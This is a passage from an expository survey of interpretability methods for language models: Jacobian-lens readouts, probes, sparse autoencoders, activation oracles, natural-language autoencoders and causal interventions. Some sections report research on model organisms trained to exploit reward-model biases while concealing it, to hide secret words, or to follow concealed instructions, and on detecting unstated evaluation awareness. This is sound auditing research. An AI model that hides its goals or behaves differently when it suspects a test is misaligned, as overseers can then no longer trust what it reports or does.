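The measure $s$ is 0 for pure Japan and 1 for pure France. In the early layers, $s$ roughly follows the mixture, so an input that is 30% France gives about 0.3. From around layer 38, $s$ stays near 0 or 1 and switches abruptly at a threshold mixture, so the model represents one country rather than a blend.

An average of 0.5 over many sentences could mean that the model's activation lies between Japan and France in each sentence, or that it represents Japan in half of them and France in the other half. At the most ambiguous mixture, activations in the early layers lay in between, while those in the later layers represented one country in most sentences. The J-space part of the activation settled first. About halfway up the network, it clearly fell into two groups, one for each country, while the rest of the activation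 still often lay in between.

Most of the sharpening happened between layers 21 and 42, so the experiment supports a transition in this region but not a precise border at layer 38. It also doesn't show that a store for thoughts begins there, because a network that only identifies which country a token names would also have to settle on one country.

### About 25 vectors, but fewer ideas

To count active contents, Gurnee and colleagues rebuild each activation from a growing number of lens vectors. Adding any vector improves the fit a little, even one that points in a random direction, so the researchers stop when the next lens vector helps less than an extra random direction would. For example, if the first 25 lens vectors pass this test but the 26th removes only 0.1% of the remaining error when a random direction would remove 0.2%, the count is 25. In Sonnet 4.5, the median count is close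 to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle ones, though it varies with the text.

The J-space accounts for under 10% of the variance in a whole activation, and its share is similarly low for a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The 16 best lens vectors accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance in the result.

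The features of a sparse autoencoder also suggest that most of the model's representations lie outside the J-space. After setting aside features that only trigger the next token, Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15% of the features at any layer lined up closely with a few lens vectors. Many of the others track routine details of the text, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. A small component can still determine an answer, because variance measures a component's size rather than its importance.

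Twenty-five vectors also don't amount to 25 ideas, since "spider" and "spiders" each have their own vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas and read the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any layer between 38 and 92. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any given comma, and this number didn't grow as the list went on. At layer 79 alone, only one or two were present.

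The figure of six combines results from 14 of the 25 sampled layers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model increases its capacity by holding different concepts at different layers. Reading only one layer would probably reveal much less. The cutoff of 25 is arbitrary, but other cutoffs gave the same general pattern.

Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A few words into a list from one category, nearly all 80 members of the category counted as present, including words the model hadn't read yet and so couldn't have been remembering. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category itself, which the lens shows as many of its members. This happens partly because the lens's vectors for related words overlap, so one shared component raises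 all their scores. The word count can therefore be very high even when the model is holding only one idea.

Content also left the readout because new content replaced it, not because a certain number of tokens had gone by. When eight colours followed eight animals, colour words took over after the first colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed readable for its whole block and disappeared within a few words of the next one. Individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, as long as the category didn't change.

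A word that no longer appears in the readout is still available in the cache. The experiment measured what was active at each comma and didn't test how many words the model could recall.

### Instructions to think of something, or not to

An instruction can make a concept active while the model writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top token at several layers, sometimes with "lemon" nearby. Other layers showed "thinking", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the mental task. The last layers showed "edly", the next piece of the word. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven".

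Over many such trials, a target concept almost never reached the top of the lens when the prompt didn't mention it, but often did when the model was told to think about it. This happened more often in larger models. When the model was told to ignore the concept, the concept reached the top much less often than when the model was told to think about it, but it still sometimes did. People have a similar difficulty, known as the white bear effect, in which trying not to think of a white bear brings it to mind.

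The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues tried five to eight versions of each kind of instruction and added prompts that only mentioned the concept. For categories and sums, a bare mention was almost as effective as an instruction to concentrate. Forbidding the thought, with phrases such as "do not think about", produced about the same rate as a bare mention. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task produced a much lower rate in every model. So the models have some control over what becomes active, but much of the apparent effect of "concentrate on" comes from naming the topic. When suppression failed, the readout sometimes contained "damn" next to the unwanted concept.

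Naming a property and detecting it in a text can also happen separately. In one test, the model read a piece of JavaScript after an instruction to imagine that it was Python. "Python" rose in the lens's list, but the part of the activation outside the J-space hardly moved towards the values it has for real Python code. Tests on verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave the same result. Real examples sometimes had the opposite effect. A sentence in the past tense strongly changed the part outside the J-space, while "past" stayed low on the list.

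### Questions that bring in a label

A question can activate a concept without naming it. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by putting two different questions before the same passage, which led up to an adjective. When the model was asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When it was asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage.

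The same thing happened with tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" even when no label for the dialect was readable. In each case the model used the property under both questions, and the label became active mainly when the model had to name the property.

Nobody knows how a question does this. Gurnee and colleagues suspect a process like selective attention in people, but they haven't identified the components that let a concept in.

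Competition between tasks may play a part, and calculating seems to take up more room than holding an idea. When the model had to think of both citrus fruits and farm animals while copying, the two topics shared tokens about as often as they would if neither affected the other. If one was in the lens's top ten, the other was too in 46% of cases, against 53% in a control that took the two topics from separate prompts. A concept and a sum rarely shared a token (9% of cases, against 29% in the control). For example, the fruit might be readable at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". Adding the second task also reduced the share of trials in which the answer appeared near the top of the lens from 95% to 72%.

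### How content gets from one position to the next

The residual stream starts afresh at every token, so if a word like "animal" can be read from it at ten positions in a row, attention must have copied the word forward or the model must have recomputed it each time.

Gurnee and colleagues searched the weights for heads that specialise in such copying. For each head, they passed the lens vectors through the matrices that determine what the head writes. They then tested whether the head writes these vectors more strongly than random directions, and whether the vector for a word such as "dog" comes out closer to the original "dog" vector than to the vectors for other words. They selected the 1% of heads in the middle layers that scored best on both tests. Most of these relay heads are in the first half of the readable band.

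They then set the output of these heads to zero at every position and compared the top 25 lens tokens before and after. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Effect of disabling heads | Relay heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the model's top next token changes | 5% | 2% |
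| Reports of an injected concept (0.54 with all heads working) | 0.09 | About the same, or slightly higher |

The last row comes from a test of whether the model can report a concept that an experimenter puts into its activations. Gurnee and colleagues added the lens vector of a word, such as "lightning", at every token of the user's message. In that message, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. To answer, the model had to carry the concept from the message to its reply, which it rarely did without the relay heads.

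The effect was smaller on ordinary text, where disabling the relay heads removed about eight of the 25 tokens and disabling random heads removed three or four. Other heads may have carried the remaining 17 or so, or the model may have derived them again from the nearby text. In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find the evidence for specialised relays inconclusive. The scores are averages, so the heads might carry only some of the lens vectors, or carry them imperfectly.

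Information that attention carries forward may also change form. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes work by Bogdan and Lindsey on how models store the names and traits of people and things in a text. Models store this information in one form while the text is about that person or thing and in another once the text has moved on, and Bogdan and Lindsey call these forms slots. When asked explicitly, the model can access only what is in the slot for the current entity. Suppose a story introduces Anna, a doctor, and then turns to Ben, a pilot. The activation at that point may still contain Anna's profession, but in a slot that the model can't report from. A readout designed for the current slot could miss it, and someone relying on that readout would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

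### The comparison with a global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds little at once, so contents compete to enter it. Those that succeed enter suddenly, which neuroscientists call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude, though they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

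Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, see many parallels but also important differences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they point out that 25 concepts would be far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. They suspect the number is too high because several tokens can describe one object or scene, and suggest that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind". The word lists that Gurnee and colleagues added after the commentary's first draft partly support this view.

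Butlin and colleagues worry that the count could also be too low, because counting lens vectors will miss any concepts the model holds that have no token of their own. Both errors can occur in the same count, which may include one idea several times and omit another. Neither 25 nor six is therefore a reliable measure of the model's capacity, though both indicate what to expect from the lens.

In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache also noted that nobody had shown ignition in the J-space. Later tests with blended words show something like ignition, as the model goes from a graded mixture to a definite choice. They accept this, and the moderate drop in performance when the model does two tasks at once, as signs of limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

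Their main objection about persistence is that the brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once for each token and then stops. They say two mechanisms may make up for this, since successive layers can carry out successive steps and each new token feeds the model's output back in as input. But neither mechanism keeps an activation going without new tokens, so a concept that is readable throughout a paragraph is more like something repeatedly recreated than something held continuously.

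Butlin and colleagues ask whether the readable contents form a unified stream, in which what is active now influences what gets in next. Representations that are easy to report and use in reasoning might instead become active through separate mechanisms, for example one for arithmetic and one for fiction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the network's MLPs amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and take this as a sign that many parts of the network read from a common store. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens selects for vectors with large effects on the output, so it would probably find influential vectors even if they had little else in common.

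Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test of persistence that might help. According to research on conditioning they cite, people can learn to link two events separated by a pause only if they are aware of the first one. Dehaene and colleagues report that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested an equivalent test for Claude, using sequences in which the first word determines the last and the number of words between them varies. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space contents made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

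## Probes, feature dictionaries and decoders that answer in sentences

A vocabulary lens reads out only concepts that fit in one token. Reading out anything more requires training or a second run of the model. Methods for doing this range from probes, which give a yes-or-no answer to one question, to decoders, which generate several paragraphs about an activation.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier for one property that the researcher chooses in advance, such as whether a text is in French. Building one takes four steps:

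1. Collect texts with and without the property, and label them.
2. Run the model on each text and save the activation $h$ at one layer and position.
3. Fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$ is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the others.
4. Measure the accuracy on texts that played no part in the fit.

After that, each reading takes a single dot product, so a probe can run on every token of a long text.

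A probe's accuracy on its training texts means little, because with 2,000 texts and activations of 2,560 entries, training can nearly always find weights that fit even random labels. Researchers therefore train a second probe on shuffled labels and test it on new texts, where it should do no better than chance. If it does better, information has leaked from the training set into the test set. This can happen when activations from the same document end up in both sets with the same random label, because the probe can then score well just by recognising the document.

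A second control is to test the probe on topics that were absent from training. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for French texts, the second is 1 for texts about food, and all the French training texts are recipes while all the English ones are news. The training activations are then (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a probe with $w = (2, 2)$ and $b = -2$ classifies them perfectly. A French contract has activation (1, 0), so the probe gives it a score of 0, which is a probability of 0.5 that the text is French. The probe has learned a mixture of "French" and "food", which can be detected only by testing it on the new topic.

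A probe can pass both controls and still detect information that the model never uses. It detects whatever a later layer could read with a weighted sum, even if no layer does. The classifiers in Gong's memory test, for example, found information that the models used little. High accuracy therefore shows that the information is active, but not that the output depends on it.

### Sparse autoencoders

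A probe can't find a property that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its own list of features from a large collection of activations. Its encoder converts an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z_i$, none of them negative. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's fixed vector and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. A common form of training minimises

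$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and every feature vector has length 1. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths that sum to 2, or from the single feature (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of about 1.41. The single feature has the smaller penalty, so training tends to give a combination its own feature if the combination is common, but usually not if it is rare.

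The list contains many more features than the activation has dimensions. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives typical sizes of 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes down what they have in common. To check this label, someone uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this check can't distinguish what a feature does from something that merely occurs alongside it. A feature that is active on "Seine" and "Eiffel Tower" might be labeled "Paris" although it responds to anything French, and no one would notice the mistake until they tried a text about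 Marseille. They also note that the training objective doesn't require the features to make sense to people.

Bhalla and colleagues tested feature names by strengthening a feature labelled with a simple topic, such as coffee, chess or snow, and checking whether the model's text then mentioned the topic. They did the same with probes and vocabulary lenses on four small models. The lenses generally did best. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that many of the autoencoder features had wrong labels, and that the probes had learned accidental correlations like the one in the recipe example.

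Sparse autoencoders also miss concepts that are rare in their training text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the biases, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. It did not reliably help the agents find the cause. In an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an autoencoder whose training text included the documents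 about the study.

### Patchscopes

A language model could in principle describe an activation in words. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed Patchscopes, a method that does this without training. The researcher saves an activation from one run and starts a second run on a prompt such as "The meaning of X is". At the position of X, the researcher replaces the model's activation with the saved one and lets the model continue the sentence.

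The weakness is that the model has never processed such a vector in that position. An activation from layer 20 may differ considerably in form from the vectors the lower layers normally process. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fed activations to an untrained copy of the model as if they were token embeddings, the copy produced nonsense. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) also found that untrained models did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions about activations, though they think the wording of the prompts was probably the cause.

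### Activation oracles

A model can learn to read such vectors if it is trained on examples with correct answers. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found a way to produce such examples, called LatentQA. They generated conversations that begin with an instruction telling the assistant how to behave, for example like a pirate. The decoder receives activations from the conversation, but not its text, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The instruction determines the correct answer, and training makes the decoder more likely to give it.

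Karvonen and colleagues added two more kinds of training data. The first consists of yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. The second requires no labels. The decoder gets 1 to 20 activations and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. They call a decoder with this broad training an activation oracle. Training on about a million examples took only 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

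The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, the software adds the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own vector $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, the software adds a vector of length 10. This lets one oracle accept activations from different layers without separate tuning.

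One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that followed a concealed instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

An oracle may give a good answer by reconstructing the nearby text and inferring the answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. If it recovers the words "at the funeral" and is asked about the mood, it can answer "sad" even if the activation contains no representation of mood. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained decoders.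 The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Text inversion can't explain these results because the facts were not in the text, but the oracles are of limited use when most of their answers are wrong.

Results on less artificial tasks are worse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong and confidently made things up when asked for specifics. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to LatentQA's questions, many of which ask for details the activations may not contain, so training rewards guessing. They had a language model write new questions about what a model would reason next, worded so that the reasoning so far didn't give the answer away. With this and other changes, the average score on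 their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance. Even oracles they trained for particular narrow tasks did no better than simple linear probes.

An oracle's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" whatever the question. On one test for flattery of the user, an oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated cases with flattery from those without it well, with an AUC of 0.83. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* likewise compares scores when it asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". It also asks with the two options reversed, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

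For open questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend asking ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On a secret-word test, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer.

Agreement does not protect against systematic errors. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes separate oracles trained on the activations of models that were hiding different secret words. According to a blog post on the same experiments, each oracle developed a blind spot for the word its own model was hiding and was usually confident when it failed. A linear classifier could still find the word inside the failing oracle, and disabling some of the oracle's later layers restored the right answer. The oracle thus had the information but did not use it, just as a model may not use information that a probe finds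 in it.

### Natural-language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid both problems with the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a description without being asked anything in particular. It consists of two models, both derived from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

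$$\lVert h - \text{reconstruction}(z) \rVert^2$$

All the vectors have length 1, so the error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the error as $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, which is 0.2 for a cosine of 0.9. Researchers usually report the share of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the share is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

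The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is a choice of words, which rules out regression, so it learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, because otherwise the two may end up using gibberish that only they can decode. To write this text, Claude read the beginnings of many documents and guessed what a language model would be thinking about where each broke off. After this initial training, the NLA explains about 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80% for three Claude models.

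The descriptions have led to findings that researchers then confirmed by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. With an oracle, the researchers would have had to think of the right question to ask, which would have been hard.

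In the test with the fictitious Oxford study, agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the study. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the model trained on that data, so it might have added the study from what it had learned in training, even when the activation represented only chocolate, for example. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

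Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched the descriptions for signs that Claude suspected a test. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any contained such a sign. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, but more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between evaluations and ordinary work, but object that it could represent how artificial the prompts look rather than a belief about being tested.

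NLAs take far more compute than the other readouts. Reinforcement learning of an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took 16 GPUs a day and a half. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take roughly 5 million tokens, which is about the practical limit. But an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss of accuracy.

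### Invented descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims that gave a detail. Claims about the model's thinking can't be checked against the text as these were, and there is no reason to assume they are more accurate.

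Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective permits false descriptions. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain as much as a true one. If a verbaliser described every text about dogs as being about cats, and vice versa, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly.

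The experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to this. The researchers trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses and the other from statements Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were still implausible. The first one's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

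A likely reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of the description. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph, which describes that word, reached 67%. The false claims may also have carried information, as in the dogs and cats example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which hardly affected the reconstruction. This rules out codes that depend on word choice, but not consistent falsehoods, because those survive translation.

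The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training data. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims but explained only 61% of the variance, so explaining more of the variance doesn't mean the descriptions are more truthful.

As a precaution, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. They also edit descriptions and test the effect on the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the line on the new rhyme about half the time.

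Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reward the NLA directly for true claims, using another model as judge. Adding this reward for a short final phase of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made them vague. For an announcement by a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA invented student clubs at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward throughout wrote of a "likely university setting".

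They also found that NLAs can reveal things a model fails to report. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's age group, native language or historical period from the NLA's descriptions than from the writer's own text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions may add little for a reader that capable. All scores rose early in training, but after the first 100 steps the descriptions became less informative about historical period and about how the model solved mathematics problems, even as the reconstructions improved.

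One score that stopped rising measured whether a description shows that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and others in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Even a true description of an activation may therefore not show what the model used.

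### Querying altered records of a text

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) study how models store relations between people. They alter the model's internal record of a text, hold it fixed, and ask the model questions about it, rather than training a decoder.

In one experiment, researchers saved the activations for "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and for "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". The model treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family. If the activations at "Eve" had contained the fact that her mother is Daisy, the model should have named Daisy as her mother instead.

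Qin and colleagues conclude that the model stores a name and a role separately and adds them:

$$a(\text{name}, \text{role}) \approx \phi(\text{name}) + \psi(\text{role})$$

If this is right, the difference between a name's activations in two roles should contain only the change of role. The researchers computed this difference from one set of names, then added it to one person's activation in another text and subtracted it from a second person's. The model then mostly answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

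In their last experiments, Qin and colleagues altered the key-value cache itself. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model has to get from the name Beth to her role, from there to the mother's role, and then to the name in that role. The first step needs cached entries with the name in the key and the role in the value, and the last step needs the reverse. The researchers found a small set of entries of each kind, spread over many layers. They then took the entries that lead from Alice's role to her name and replaced the values with Daisy's. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother.

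No family tree fits both answers, so one question isn't enough to establish what a model has stored. A researcher who asked only for Alice's daughter would have found the memory intact. The pattern was similar across 11 open models and 14 kinds of relation, wherever the model could do the task. However, the texts contained only three names and two statements, and the published results are shifts in the probabilities of answers, which don't show how often the edits succeed.

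### Choosing a readout

For a concept with a one-token name, a vocabulary lens is the cheap alternative to everything in this table.

| Readout | What one must know beforehand | Cost | Form of the answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The property, with labelled examples | Very low once labels exist | A probability | Detects a correlated property, or one the model doesn't use |
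| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing, but features need names afterwards | A large training run and many labels, then cheap to run | A list of active features with strengths | Wrong labels, no feature for rare concepts |
| Patchscopes | A suitable second prompt | No training, one extra run per reading | A phrase or sentence | Nonsense, strong dependence on the prompt |
| Activation oracle | The question to ask | About 10 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, then one run per question | An answer to the question | Confident guesses, answers inferred from nearby text |
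| Natural-language autoencoder | Nothing | Hundreds of GPU-hours for a 27-billion-parameter model, then about 500 tokens per activation | Several short paragraphs | Invented details |
| Altered activations or cache | The relation to test, with matched texts | No training, but several runs per test | The model's own answers | One question gives an incomplete picture |

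## Testing whether a content is used by changing it

Any readout can show content that doesn't affect the answer. To find out whether a model uses "spider" to reach the answer "8", researchers change the part of the activation that represents "spider" while the model runs and check whether the answer changes to match. They call such a change an intervention.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The two prompts usually differ in one respect, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is". The procedure has three steps:

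1. Run the model on the honey sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the web sentence, but at one layer and one position replace the activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from "8" towards "6", then repeat for other layers and positions.

A common measure is the gap between the two answers' scores. If "8" leads by 4 in the web run, trails by 4 in the honey run and leads by 2 after the patch, the patch accounts for (4 − 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.25 of the difference between the runs.

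Copying a whole activation can be uninformative. At the last layer above "is", the patch always produces "6", whether or not the model had represented a bee, because the only remaining step is to convert the vector into a prediction. Patches at lower layers are more informative. As a control, the researcher can patch in an activation from another sentence about spiders. The answer should stay at "8". If it doesn't, the patch has changed more than the model's representation of the animal.

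Averaging over many prompts makes the change more specific. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this for the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", where the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn. The researchers averaged the activations over prompts with some other value in place of 21, subtracted the average over prompts with 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This flipped the model's answer around layer 71 and had no effect at earlier or later layers. The same method worked for 42 around layer 79 and for 49 only in the last few layers. These depths fit the order of the calculation, because changing the 21 has no effect once the model has used it. The averages don't involve the lens, so they are an independent check on its readings.

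Ablation removes a component. To remove a direction $v$ from an activation $h$, the researcher subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Ablating the direction $v = (1, 0, 0)$ from the activation $h = (3, 1, 5)$ gives $(0, 1, 5)$. Removing a random direction is too weak a control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions an activation has almost no component along a random direction, so removing it hardly changes anything. A fair control changes the activation by the same amount as the ablation does, at the same layers and positions.

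Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activation, $h' = h + \alpha v$. The control is to add other vectors of the same length. The researcher should also try a range of strengths $\alpha$. When it is unclear what kind of text Qwen 3.6 27B is reading, the lens shows Chinese tokens, such as the Chinese for "what does it mean". Neel Nanda's group steered the model away from these tokens, and it became worse at working out what it was reading. Nanda considers this decent evidence that the tokens matter, but cautions that it is always hard to rule out that steering has broken the model.

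### The coordinate swap

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two Jacobian-lens vectors in the activation. Let $v_s$ be the vector for "spider" and $v_t$ the one for "ant", and let the matrix $V$ have these two vectors as its columns. The swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ finds the amounts of the two vectors that best fit the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges these amounts.

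With $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0, 1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 1, 5)$, the amounts are 3 of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Exchanging them means subtracting 2 from the first entry and adding 2 to the second, so $h' = (1, 3, 5)$. The 5 stands for everything else in the activation and is unchanged. At double strength, the swap subtracts and adds 4 instead, which gives $(-1, 5, 5)$.

Real lens vectors overlap. If $v_t$ were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the amounts would be 2.25 and 1.25, and the swap would give (2.6, 1.8, 5). The change is about a third as large as before because the swap doesn't change what the two concepts have in common.

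The researchers make the exchange at every token position over a range of layers, because editing only one position could leave copies elsewhere for attention to retrieve.

This is the edit that turned 8 into 6 in the sentence about the animal that spins webs. It tests the prediction that later layers look up the leg count of whatever animal the activation represents. The prompt still mentioned webs and contained neither "ant" nor "6", so the model can't have copied the new answer from the text.

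### Swapping an unspoken step

The swap also works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line began. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had influenced an earlier word.

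Another test used a prompt in which the outcome of the model's last choice, option A, had made it either happy or sad. The model had to reply with one letter, either repeating its choice or switching. At the final full stop, the lens showed words for repeating in the happy version and words for switching in the sad one. Exchanging these two sets of words reversed the choice in both versions. Nanda finds no good alternative explanation for this result.

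Gurnee and colleagues measured how often such swaps succeed on 50 questions that each require one unspoken step. They drew each replacement at random from the same category, so an animal was replaced with another animal. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

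The effects of swaps within the sum are even harder to explain as damage. Replacing 21 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 changed the top answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7, so the effect of the same number depended on which step it replaced. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model probably does the first addition in a form that the lens vectors don't capture.

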